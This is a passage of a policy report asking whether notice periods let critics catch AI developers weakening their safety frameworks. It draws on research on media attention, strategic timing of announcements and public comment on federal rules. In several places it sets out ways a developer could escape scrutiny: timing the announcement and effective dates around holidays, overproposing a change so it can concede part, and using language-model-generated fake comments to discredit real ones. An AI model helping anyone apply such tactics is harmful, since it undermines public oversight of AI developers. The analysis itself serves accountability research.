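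The third feature is that the problem is not intrinsically exciting, or no longer is. Downs's example was the urban riots of the 1960s, which held attention while television showed them every night. AI risk does not fit this description well, since the possible end of humanity is dramatic and new models and incidents keep giving reporters new stories. But drama does not guarantee lasting attention. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) compares the current alarm to predictions after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilization, and to later predictions of nuclear war. Mueller argues that such fears are usually exaggerated, but his examples also show that the public can live with a frightening possibility for decades without acting on it.

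An amendment that loosens a safety framework fits Downs's description better than AI risk as a whole does. It harms nobody on the day it is announced, it may let customers have a new model sooner, and its text is dull. The public could stay interested in AI for years and still lose interest in a particular amendment within days.

### Concern about AI and attention to a policy

Polls from the autumn of 2026 show widespread concern about AI. In an AP-NORC survey published in October, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

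These numbers measure settled opinion, which people can hold without following the news. They do not measure how many Americans have heard of a safety framework or would notice if a company weakened one. Greenblatt's 2025 objection to Anthropic's footnote had a potential audience of millions of people worried about AI, but very few of them can have known about the footnote.

People can also be concerned about an issue without making it a priority. Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* reports that Democrats in the United States typically had a large lead over Republicans when polls asked which party would handle the environment better. Yet only 4 percent of voters in 1984, 10 percent in 1988 and 5 percent in 1992 said the environment was the most important issue in their choice. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published on October 29, reports that the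 economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. Seven weeks earlier, AI had been one of the biggest stories in the country.

Settled concern still saves critics time, because they can tell people that a company plans to drop one of its protections without first persuading most of them that AI is dangerous. A company that knows this may also be more cautious about what it announces. But the concern puts no pressure on the company, however many people share it, unless someone connects it to the planned change during the notice period.

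### The surge of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward AI that could improve itself. SiliconANGLE reported that hundreds of industry observers responded. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

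Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report from September 10, says that 100 million people had seen the posts. By September 13 the thread had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog. If both figures count views, the thread gained roughly 50 million a day at first and 23 million a day over the next three days. That slowdown of more than half within a week is much as the studies of single events would predict.

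That measures interest in one thread, but the subject spread well beyond it. Coxon appeared on television with Anderson Cooper, and Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, complained about the coverage in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Seven weeks later, on October 28, International Business Times UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* (2026) covered Nate Soares, a researcher who puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 50 percent. But one article shows only that the subject had not disappeared, and extinction risk had received some coverage before September too.

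None of these figures shows how much of the surge remained by late November. A count of total views can only rise, and the AP-NORC and Quinnipiac polls each give a single reading from around the time of the surge. The 2025 YouGov survey asked a different question, so the difference between its 53 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent does not measure the effect of the resignation. The YouGov result does show that a majority already thought the danger was real, and that the September rise was mainly in attention. Measuring the decline would require a daily count of searches or articles, or a poll question repeated from August to November.

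The medians used in the earlier table imply that attention eleven weeks after a peak is roughly 0.8 percent of its highest level. A peak of 50 million views a day would therefore fall to about 400,000 a day. This number is only an illustration, because the medians come from Wikipedia articles about disasters and deaths, but it suggests that a very large surge can leave a bigger audience than most policy changes ever get.

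Organizations that follow AI safety continuously kept covering it, but their focus changed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) led with the resignation on September 15. Two weeks later it led with a US-China dialogue on AI and also covered discussions among AI companies about auditing each other. On October 13 it led with an accord that six AI companies had signed at the White House. It is uncertain whether the resignation led to any of these developments. If it did, the surge of attention may have created institutions that remained after the public moved on, as Downs predicted.

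Coxon's resignation is also evidence against a simple reading of the cycle, in which people grow more bored each time a warning is repeated. Paddo calculates that the thread got 28 times as many views as the one in which Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, explained his resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Changes in how X distributes and counts posts may account for part of the difference. Still, a similar warning from a less senior person drew a far larger audience two years later. Each surge of attention to AI risk may be larger than the last, a pattern closer to a series of Holt and Barkemeyer's steps than to a single rise and fall.

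### Short notice inside a long cycle

Downs's stages last months or years, and the notice periods under discussion last weeks, so a developer could announce a weaker safety policy and put it into effect within a single stage. If Anthropic had announced such a change on the day Coxon resigned, with the same 35 days' notice it gave customers for its new usage policy, the change would have taken effect on October 13. Reporters would have been looking for stories about AI safety for much of that time. In a quiet period, only people who monitor developers' policies all the time might respond within the 35 days.

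The stage of the issue-attention cycle probably matters more than the length of the notice period. Little further attention is lost by extending the notice beyond the first month, whereas a surge in attention to AI can multiply the peak many times. It is hard to identify the stage as it happens. September 2026 could have been the public's alarmed discovery of AI risk or one of the spasmodic recurrences that follow the cycle. But a company or a critic only needs to know whether people are paying unusual attention to AI during the notice period, which is easy to see.

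Companies' behavior also supports this view. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) used language models to find 9,917 public positions that 836 large American companies took between 2008 and 2025 on nine partisan issues, such as climate change and abortion. Companies took more positions on an issue in the month when news coverage or Google searches peaked, and the increase faded afterward. The study found no evidence that companies took more positions after advocacy groups campaigned against them or their sector.

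Anthropic's response to the resignation fits this pattern. Within five days its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed and published a plan under which, according to paddo, the company would keep building. Companies may therefore be most willing to make concessions while public attention is high. But taking a public position is much easier than giving up a freedom the company wants. Conway and colleagues also did not study whether companies changed their internal rules.

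A small concession can also end public pressure. *Why Do Issues Whose Time Has Come Stick Around?*, a study of gun control, describes how attention to many issues collapses once policymakers respond, even superficially. A developer that faced an outcry during a notice period could clarify a definition or add a reporting duty, keep the other weakened terms, and expect most people to consider the matter closed.

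A longer notice period is more likely to overlap with an unplanned surge in public interest, an advantage that the decay curves leave out. Suppose surges like the one in September 2026 begin at random, on average once a year. The chance that at least one begins during a notice period is about 9 percent if the period lasts 35 days and about 39 percent if it lasts 180 days. If one did, critics could point to the pending loosening while the public was interested and the company could still withdraw it. Someone would need to have tracked the change through the quiet months, which is a job for people who monitor these policies continuously.

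## Friday releases and crowded news days

A notice period might happen to overlap with a surge of public interest in AI, but a developer can also pick its dates to avoid attention. It could announce a weaker policy on a Friday evening, or just before an election, when reporters are busy. Researchers have found good evidence that a crowded news day reduces coverage of other stories and that some officials take advantage of this. The evidence that Fridays help hide bad news is more mixed.

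### How one story crowds out another

A newscast has a fixed length and a newspaper has a limited number of reporters, so a story gets less coverage when something bigger happens at the same time, an effect known as crowding out. Its consequences are hard to measure because important events attract both more coverage and a stronger official response, whether or not the coverage causes the response. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief*, avoided this problem by studying natural disasters abroad, whose severity is unrelated to what else is on American television.

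A storm in India killed 278 people in May 1999, on the day that a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the American government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. Two days later the American ambassador declared that storm a disaster, which made its victims eligible for aid.

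Eisensee and Strömberg examined 5,212 disasters between 1968 and 2002. They measured "news pressure" as the minutes a typical evening newscast gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after each disaster. When news pressure was 2.4 minutes higher, the chance that the networks covered a disaster fell by 4 percentage points and the chance of American relief fell by 3. These are large effects, since the networks covered only about 10 percent of disasters and about 20 percent received relief. During the Olympic Games, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6. The Olympics don't affect how deadly a disaster is, so the drop in relief was most plausibly caused by the drop in coverage.

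News coverage had the strongest effect on relief for disasters that would make the news only if little else was happening. For these, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points, with a standard error of 25. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points. An amendment to a safety framework is usually a similarly marginal story for the general press, so its coverage probably depends heavily on what else happens that week.

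News timing can also help critics. When the researchers dropped the third of observations with the highest news pressure, the effects were as large or larger. Much of the effect therefore comes from quiet periods, when minor stories make the news. A developer that announced a weaker safety policy in a slow week could get more coverage than the change would normally attract.

These results may not fully apply to AI developers. A website can always publish one more article, although its reporters and readers still have limited time. Sending aid after a televised disaster also costs a government little and makes it look good, whereas a developer that reverses a decision to weaken its safety policy gives up a freedom it wants.

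### Whether attention is a fixed pool

Crowding out seems to depend on how closely two subjects are related. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 645.5 million reposts on the social network Bluesky between September 2025 and August 2026. The war between Iran, the United States and Israel began about halfway through that period, on February 28, 2026. If people had a fixed amount of attention, other subjects would have lost as much of it as the war gained.

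The Iran war drew in many users who had previously shared little about any conflict. Users who shared more about it also tended to share more about Israel and Palestine, while other political topics and nonpolitical topics more consistently made up a smaller share of their reposts. The war in Ukraine fell between these two patterns, although nearly half of the users who had focused on it among the three conflicts switched their focus to Iran. Some of that shift had reversed by the summer.

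A subject can lose share without losing attention, because a user who reposts more overall can still repost as much about it as before. The study also did not separate posts about AI from other posts. But its main finding agrees with one from television. Eisensee and Strömberg found that networks were more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. They had expected the earlier coverage to reduce the networks' interest in the next disaster.

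A developer that wants to hide a loosening of its safety policy should prefer a day with a big story about something other than AI, because a dramatic AI story could make reporters more interested in the change. Announcing the loosening alongside a new model, in the hope that the model will distract people, carries the same risk. The release of Claude Opus 4 seems to have drawn attention to Anthropic's edited footnote.

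The Iran war also shows how luck can hurt critics. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework took effect on February 24, 2026, four days before the war began. If Anthropic had announced it that day with 35 days' notice, it would have taken effect on March 31, and critics would have competed with war coverage for space in the general press for nearly the whole period. A longer notice period is more likely to overlap with a distraction, as well as with a surge of attention that helps critics, but a distraction does less harm if the notice period outlasts it.

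### Officials who choose their moment

The best evidence of strategic timing comes from American presidents. In *Media attention and strategic timing in politics*, Djourelova and Durante (2022) studied executive orders, which are instructions to the government that a president can issue without a vote in Congress. The president fully controls the date, much as a developer does when it changes its own safety framework.

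Djourelova and Durante collected 1,647 executive orders signed between 1979 and 2016 and compared their dates with news pressure on the evening newscasts. They left out stories about the orders themselves, which would have made signing days look busier. When the president's party did not control Congress, five more minutes of news pressure on the following day raised the chance of a signing from about 10 percent to 12.3 percent. They found no such pattern when the president's party controlled Congress.

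Two further results make coincidence unlikely. The pattern appeared only for orders likely to attract attention or criticism, such as those on subjects where the president and Congress had recently disagreed. It also appeared only for news the White House could have predicted, such as political and sporting events. Presidents were no more likely to sign orders around major earthquakes, terrorist attacks or mass shootings, even though these dominated the news too.

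The timing was aimed at the day after the signing, probably because of how coverage develops. First-day reports often quote the president, while second-day reports are more negative and more likely to include reactions from Congress. Coverage of an AI developer may similarly begin with the company's explanation and then turn to critics who have had time to read the document. But critics of a safety framework can take much longer to respond than members of Congress. Greenblatt objected to Anthropic's footnote nine days after the edit, so a distraction lasting a day or two would not have affected the objection.

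The benefit to presidents seems to have been modest. Five more minutes of news pressure reduced a new order's airtime on newscasts by about 75 percent, but newscasts seldom mentioned orders at all. Under divided government, coverage of an order was associated with a rise of only about 0.7 percentage points in disapproval of the president, though presidents or their staff apparently thought even that was worth avoiding.

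*Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* (Durante and Zhuravskaya, 2018) found similar behavior in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict between 2000 and 2011. On the day before predictable events that would dominate American news, Israel was more likely to carry out attacks that risked killing civilians and that it could easily have postponed. The paper found no such pattern in Palestinian attacks.

Both studies suggest that strategic timing is most likely when someone expects critics to respond and can move the date without losing much. AI developers often expect criticism, because several organizations and many individuals now look for weaknesses in their policies, but they can only sometimes move the date so easily. A company that must change a rule before releasing a finished model may lose a lot of money by waiting for a day when the change would get less attention.

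### Companies and Fridays

Most research on how companies time bad news concerns earnings reports. In *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet (2009) compared how share prices responded to earnings reported on Fridays and on other weekdays. The immediate response to Friday reports was 15 percent weaker, and trading volume was 8 percent lower, but the response over the following weeks was 70 percent stronger. They concluded that investors paid less attention on Fridays and caught up later.

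If critics of AI developers behave like these investors, a Friday announcement mostly delays their response rather than preventing it. With a month's notice, a critic who misses the announcement on Friday and reads it the following Wednesday still has more than three weeks to respond before the policy takes effect. Notice is therefore a fairly good remedy, provided that the critic eventually finds out.

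In *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) argued that investors respond weakly to news from the kind of companies that announce on Fridays, whatever day it comes out. Once they corrected for this difference between companies, the Friday effect disappeared. In a second paper that year, they took the time of day into account and found that companies released their worst earnings news on Friday evenings. Companies that reported then were also less likely to hold a conference call, where investors could have asked questions.

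*Market (In)attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements* (deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock, 2015) found that managers tended to report bad news after the market had closed and on days when many other companies were reporting, and that earnings got less attention at those times. Managers also reported more bad news on Fridays, but the researchers found no drop in attention then, so some managers may be using an ineffective tactic. Similarly, an AI developer that published a weakened safety policy on a Friday could have meant to hide it without succeeding.

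DeHaan and colleagues also found that managers with bad news gave less advance warning of when they would report it. This result bears most directly on notice periods. The warning concerned the date of an announcement, whereas notice of a loosened policy would reveal what was changing. Still, the result suggests that companies shorten the warning when they have something to hide and are free to do so. If a rule let each developer choose a "reasonable" notice period, the worst changes might get the shortest periods.

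Fridays may matter more for a less specialized audience. *The Friday Effect* (Diestre, Barber and Santaló, 2020) examined drug-safety alerts from the US Food and Drug Administration between 1999 and 2016. People shared Friday alerts 34 percent less on social media than alerts from other weekdays, and between 23 and 66 percent fewer news articles mentioned them. The researchers estimate that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would reduce side effects from the drug by 9 to 12 percent. Alerts about companies that had lobbied the agency were more likely to come out on a Friday. The objection about earnings could also apply here, since Friday alerts may differ from others in ways that are hard to observe.

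These results may differ because professional investors have money at stake and read company news every day, while doctors, patients and general reporters do not. People who continuously monitor AI developers are more like the investors, and automated trackers such as ConductAtlas run every day. A Friday announcement would probably reduce the wider audience that critics reach, but it would rarely keep the critics themselves from noticing the change.

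### Whether both dates can fall badly

A developer that gives no notice can choose its release date at the last minute. On the morning of September 11, 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser to the British government, suggested that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury." Djourelova and Durante found no sign that presidents used unexpected events this way, perhaps because an executive order takes time to prepare. But a company that had already finished a new framework could publish it within hours of a disaster.

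The current rules give developers even more freedom. OpenAI could change its Frontier Governance Framework and then pick a convenient day within the 30 days it has to publish the change. Suppose, for illustration, that one working day in ten is bad for critics. A 30-day window contains about 21 working days, so there is an 89 percent chance that it includes at least one bad day.

With a fixed notice period, the developer's choice of announcement date also sets the date the loosened policy takes effect. If one working day in ten were bad for public scrutiny, and those days were scattered at random, only one announcement date in a hundred would put both dates on bad days. A developer would wait an average of 10 working days for a bad announcement date, but 100 working days, or about 20 weeks, for both dates to be bad. Few companies would hold back a model that long to avoid criticism.

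Some bad days for public attention are predictable, however, and a calendar makes it easy to find two that are separated by the notice period. A developer that announced a weaker policy on Wednesday, November 25, 2026, the day before Thanksgiving, with 30 days' notice would put it into effect on Christmas Day. The length of the notice period also determines the weekday on which the change takes effect. After a Friday announcement, 30 days' notice ends on a Sunday, 35 on a Friday, 60 on a Tuesday, and 90 on a Thursday. A rule could prevent most of this by requiring both dates to fall between Tuesday and Thursday and away from public holidays.

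A developer can plan both the announcement and the effective date around other events only if those events are predictable, such as elections, holidays, major sporting events and its own product launches. It can announce a loosening during a crisis, but it cannot know whether there will be another crisis when the change takes effect five weeks later. Product launches may be the most useful because the developer can schedule one for the effective date, but news about its own models could also remind reporters of the change.

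If a developer announced a weaker policy and put it into effect on dates that each drew little coverage, critics would still have the ordinary days in between. But reporters seldom return to a story they missed. In Eisensee and Strömberg's study, 85 percent of the disasters that made the news did so on only one day, and networks usually ran their first story within days or not at all. Critics who learned of the change two weeks after a badly timed announcement might need to give reporters something new, such as a staff letter or an expert analysis.

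In their summary for VoxEU, an economics website, Djourelova and Durante write that they found no strategic timing for orders the White House had announced to the press in advance. This doesn't show that notice removes the incentive for strategic timing, because presidents chose which orders to announce, and the researchers suggest that the White House had no interest in concealing those. A developer that had to announce a loosening it would rather hide would still have reason to choose the date carefully.

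### The dates AI developers have chosen

No known published study has tested whether AI developers time their policy changes to avoid attention. The table below is a very small check made for this report. It gives weekday counts for 15 dates on which three developers introduced or revised their safety frameworks.

| Developer | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
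| Anthropic | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The nine Anthropic dates are the effective dates of every version from September 2023 to July 2026. Eight come from Anthropic's policy page, and the ninth from the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI (2023) dated the first version of its Preparedness Framework Monday, December 18, 2023. It published the loosened version on Tuesday, April 15, 2025, and its separate Frontier Governance Framework on Thursday, May 28, 2026. Google DeepMind published the first three versions of its framework on Friday, May 17, 2024; Tuesday, February 4, 2025; and Monday, September 22, 2025.

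None of Anthropic's nine dates was a Friday. This is weak evidence that the company does not use Fridays to hide changes, because nine randomly chosen weekdays would include no Fridays about 13 percent of the time. Across all three developers, one of the 15 dates was a Friday, and random weekdays would include one or none about 17 percent of the time. That Friday release was the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, which created commitments rather than loosening existing ones. It came out a few days before the Seoul summit, which is an ordinary reason to publish that week.

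Most of these revisions were not clear loosenings, and a developer has little reason to hide an improvement. It would be better to compare revisions that loosened a policy with revisions that tightened it. The loosenings already described took effect on a Tuesday in April 2025, a Wednesday in May 2025, a Tuesday in February 2026 and a Wednesday in July 2026. Four weekdays chosen at random would all miss Friday 41 percent of the time, so these dates are almost no evidence of whether developers favor Fridays for loosenings.

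The evidence is less clear for other kinds of quiet or crowded news days. Two of Anthropic's nine dates came the day after a federal holiday. May 26, 2026 followed Memorial Day, and October 15, 2024 followed Columbus Day, when many private employers stay open. At least two such dates would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. A third date, April 2, 2026, was the day before Good Friday. The rewrite of February 24, 2026 took effect on the day of the president's State of the Union address, the kind of predictable event that Djourelova and Durante found presidents using. OpenAI published its loosened framework in April 2025, the day after it released the model GPT-4.1 and the day before it released another, o3.

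None of this establishes intent. Almost any date falls near a holiday, speech or product launch. Some of the coincidences also have innocent explanations. OpenAI's framework governs which models it may release, so the company would be likely to finish revising it shortly before a release. And if developers were choosing dates by the seasonal level of competing news, they would avoid May and June, when Eisensee and Strömberg found that American television had the least. Four of the 15 dates fall in those two months, and only two fall in September or November, when there was the most competing news.

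A single Friday release can be just as misleading. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on Friday, August 7, disclosing that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that it had reached this conclusion "last night," so waiting until Monday would have kept the public uninformed for longer. It published a follow-up, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, on Tuesday, August 18.

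The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. This gave outsiders an informal warning of a revision, whether or not it would loosen anything. But when a warning gives no effective date, the developer can choose one later, once it knows what else is in the news.

A convincing test would need many more revisions. Researchers could collect them from every developer that publishes a framework, have people who don't know the dates judge which ones loosened the rules, and compare news pressure on the days that followed. They would also need to measure AI news separately, because a technology reporter may be free on election day and overwhelmed when two companies release new models on the same day.

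## How many people answer when comments are invited

Advance notice that a developer is weakening a safety policy helps only if some of the people who see it respond. No AI developer is known to have invited comments on such a change before it took effect, but US government agencies have invited comments on tens of thousands of proposed rules. Most of those proposals drew a handful of comments or none, and a few drew millions.

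The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and let anyone comment on it, a procedure known as notice and comment. The agency has to consider the relevant comments and answer the significant ones before it issues the final rule. If it ignores a serious objection, a court can strike the rule down.

These comment periods last about as long as the notice periods that people propose for AI developers. *Public Commenting on Federal Agency Regulations* (Balla, 2011) reports a median length of 32 days for 703 comment periods that agencies announced in 2010, close to the 35 days' notice that Anthropic gave its customers. Balla, a political scientist, wrote the report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures.

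### The typical rule draws about a dozen comments

Balla brought together three earlier counts of comments. The median was 12 comments for 11 rules that three agencies issued under President Clinton, and none of those rules got more than 268. The median was 19 for 42 rules that 14 agencies issued in 1996, and 13 for 463 actions that the Department of Transportation completed in two periods between 1995 and 2003.

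The best recent figures come from *Public Pressure*, a dissertation chapter by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord. It covers more than 25,000 proposed rules that were open for comment between 2005 and 2020 on Regulations.gov, the government's main website for comments. Over a third received no comments and roughly another third received ten or fewer, so the median was at most ten.

Judge-Lord also counted comments by docket, the file that an agency keeps on each rule. Agencies invited comments on 42,426 dockets. Organized campaigns targeted 816 of them, and those received 99 percent of the 58 million comments, an average of about 71,000 per docket. The remaining dockets averaged 13 comments each. The ten busiest dockets received a third of all comments. The Obama administration's plan to limit carbon emissions from power plants received the most, with 4.4 million.

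The pattern was the same in 2012. Of the rules that drew any comments that year, 89 percent drew 100 or fewer, and only 102 rules drew 1,000 or more, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Most regulations get little attention*. The foundation, an open-government nonprofit, relied on Regulations.gov, which left out several agencies with controversial rules, including the Securities and Exchange Commission. One proposal, on standards for food containers, got four comments in two months, three from the industry and one from a farmer who had read about it in a government newsletter.

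These figures weaken any claim that silence during a notice period means consent. If over a third of federal rules draw no comments at all, it is common for people not to comment on a dull document.

Agencies also often skip the comment period. Nextgov's *Are citizens' voices heard in rulemaking?* (2013) describes a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, of rules published between 2003 and 2010. Agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules, those that could affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, without first inviting comments. The law allows this for some subjects and when an agency finds good cause, for example because waiting would be impracticable. An exemption from the notice period for urgent changes that weaken AI safety policies could be used just as often.

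### Late comments and second rounds

Comments on a rule may be heaviest at the end of the comment period, whereas public attention to a news event is highest at the start. An official at the Department of Transportation told Balla that large volumes of comments often arrive just before the deadline, enough to slow their posting online. Many commenters are organizations that need weeks to do research and agree on a position, so the late rush does not show that interest has grown, but it suggests that some people keep working on a proposal long after most readers would have forgotten it.

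A comment deadline could therefore give critics of a weaker AI safety policy a reason to keep following the issue through the notice period. The deadline would have to fall well before the effective date so that the developer has time to read the comments and change its mind.

Interest can also grow as a proposal becomes more concrete. The agency that ran Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, received 290 comments on a tentative model of a new fee schedule for doctors that did not yet cover every service. Its formal proposal in 1991 drew about 95,000. But doctors had income at stake, unlike most readers of an AI safety framework.

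When the Environmental Protection Agency held two comment periods on standards for industrial water pollution, the later comments were often more detailed but mostly elaborated on earlier criticisms. If the same happened with AI safety policies, a longer notice period would do more to improve existing objections than to produce new ones.

### Who comments

Nearly all the comments in the largest dockets come from campaigns, in which an advocacy group drafts a letter and asks its supporters to send it. Judge-Lord traced comments to campaigns by their shared wording and found that 100 organizations, most of them public interest groups, had mobilized more than 80 percent of the comments. Businesses seldom ran campaigns, and when they did, it was almost always to counter a large one on the other side.

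Even an organized comment campaign is usually small. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* reports that the median campaign aimed at the EPA produced 408 submissions. The average was 10,487, and only two of the 1,244 campaigns passed 500,000. By comparison, ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) describes a mass response as, for example, an agency receiving thousands of comments when it would typically get a few dozen.

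*Bridging the Participation Gap*, a report by the Center for Progressive Reform, analyzed 52,715 comments on five Biden administration climate and energy rules and described a "two-tiered" system. One tier is individuals, most of whom comment anonymously or send a campaign's letter, and the other is "repeat players," organizations that comment regularly and have the staff to do it well.

Holm and Goodwin (2025) returned to the same five rules with a larger count of 88,925 comments. They write that individuals sent 98 percent of the comments in the earlier research. The repeat players' comments were much longer and more technical, and Holm and Goodwin consider them more likely to influence an agency. One submission from two natural gas trade groups ran to 43 pages. Individuals occasionally offered something no trade group could, such as a bicycle commuter's account of 40 years of riding in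 five cities.

Industry is often the only group to comment on less famous rules. *Representative Rulemaking* (Rossi and Stack, 2023) describes a study of 90 EPA standards for hazardous air pollutants. Industry commented on all of them and supplied 81 percent of the comments. Public interest groups commented on only 48 percent of the standards, although they presumably cared about these dangerous pollutants. A consumer advocate told the Sunlight Foundation that such gaps arise because companies can hire lawyers to comment on everything, while consumer groups have to choose.

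Rossi and Stack relate this imbalance to the economist Mancur Olson's theory that people organize more readily when they have a lot to gain or lose. With federal rules, the companies that must comply usually have the most at stake, so they comment. When an AI developer loosens its own safety policy, the developer has the most to gain, and it also writes the policy. The general public might be harmed, but each person's stake is small and uncertain, and the public is the group least likely to comment on federal rules.

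AI developers are much easier to monitor than the federal government. Federal agencies publish 3,000 to 4,000 final rules a year, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together introduced or revised their safety frameworks on only 15 known dates in almost three years. A few specialists could read every revision, so a notice is less likely to draw no comments at all, though the wider public is no more likely to comment.

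### The 22 million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and received about 22 million comments. The comedian John Oliver had urged television viewers to write in. According to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151*, people who work on federal rules normally consider about a hundred comments a very robust response.

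In a 2021 report, the New York attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the FCC's 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules were submitted under false identities. Internet companies had funded a campaign that generated 8.5 million comments for repeal, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to it. A 19-year-old college student had used software to submit 7.7 million comments against repeal. The FCC approved the repeal in December 2017.

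Language models now make this kind of fraud easier because they can word every letter differently. Judge-Lord's method, which finds campaigns by their shared phrases, would miss such letters. A developer that invited public comments on a controversial plan to weaken its safety policy could receive thousands of suspicious entries and use them as an excuse to dismiss the real ones.

Even genuine mass comments are a poor guide to what the public thinks, because the people who send them are mostly those a campaign reached. The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments Should Be Discouraged* argues that they have no value in an agency's decision. That is too strong if officials care how much trouble a decision will cause them, because a large, genuine campaign at least shows that an organization is willing to spend money and effort opposing the rule.

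### Whether comments change the outcome

The number of comments seems to have little direct effect on rules. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019) covers more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at the EPA between 2012 and 2016. The agency responded to the vast majority, but its final actions showed little consistency with what the campaigns requested.

In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro studied 708 issues that commenters raised about 12 federal rules with large economic effects. Agencies agreed to 54 percent of requests to clarify the text and 38 percent of requests to change its substance, but accepted only 14 percent of legal objections. They wrote longer replies when several commenters raised the same issue, but were no more likely to agree.

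The 38 percent figure may overstate how much the agencies gave up. Shapiro suggests an agency might propose more than it wants so that it can appear responsive when it scales the proposal back. An AI developer could do the same by announcing a broader loosening of its safety policy than it needs, then withdrawing part of it after a few weeks of criticism.

For *Federal Rulemaking* (2020), GAO surveyed 52 agency offices that handled many comments, and almost all said the comment process had led to at least some substantive changes. They had an obvious reason to say so, since the law requires agencies to take comments seriously.

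The text of rules changes a great deal between proposal and final version. Leahey (2026), in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, used software to compare 954 proposed rules with their final versions, sentence by sentence. Only 32 percent of the proposed obligations survived in recognizable wording. About 13,700 disappeared, 2,050 reappeared in modified form, and agencies added about 6,700 new ones.

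Leahey measured wording, so a sentence that an agency heavily rewrote without changing its meaning would count as dropped. The comparison also did not identify why anything changed, and an agency could drop a requirement because of a court ruling, an election or its own second thoughts. The finding therefore does not show that commenters removed two-thirds of the obligations. The share of obligations that survived ranged from 19 percent at the Interior Department to 57 percent at the Treasury. Leahey offers several possible explanations, including how much an agency revises a proposal before publishing it.

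Outsiders exert much of their influence before a proposal is published. For the 90 air pollution standards that Rossi and Stack discuss, the EPA had an average of 178 contacts with outsiders while drafting each proposal, more than double the number of comments it later received. Industry accounted for 84 contacts per rule and public interest groups for 0.7. By the time an agency publishes a proposal, it has usually put a lot of work into it and is reluctant to start again. When an AI developer announces that it will loosen a safety policy, outsiders who object will likewise be arguing against a decision its leaders have already made.

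Critics of a federal rule may do better by seeking allies in Congress. In the dissertation's *Conclusion*, Judge-Lord reports that the number of a coalition's allies in Congress was the only clear predictor of success that the coalition could control. Members of Congress tended to be more involved when campaigns were large, though both may reflect how prominent the rule was. In *Iterative Hand-Coding and Computational Text Analysis*, Judge-Lord (2024) adds that policymakers typically ignored local groups and tribal governments that lacked a national organization's support.

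These results probably overstate what comments could achieve with a company. An agency that rejects a good objection without explanation risks losing in court, while a company that does so with a voluntary policy usually risks only bad publicity. But a company is freer to change a proposal in response to comments, because courts can make an agency repeat the whole procedure if it changes a proposal too much, and a developer faces no such penalty.

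### Facebook's vote on ending votes

After an outcry over its terms of service in 2009, Facebook for a time put a proposed policy change to a vote of all users if it drew more than 7,000 comments. The result was binding on the company only if at least 30 percent of active users voted.

On November 21, 2012, the day before Thanksgiving, Facebook proposed to abolish these votes. It argued that the system encouraged many comments rather than good ones. Critics easily reached 7,000 comments, and users then had a week in December to vote on the proposal, which also included changes to Facebook's data policy.

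By Facebook's count, 668,872 people voted, and 88 percent wanted to keep the existing rules. But Facebook had about a billion users, and a binding result required some 300 million votes, almost 450 times as many. The company treated the vote as advisory, adopted its proposed changes and held no more votes. A vote that June had the same outcome, with about 343,000 people taking part and 87 percent opposing the proposed changes.

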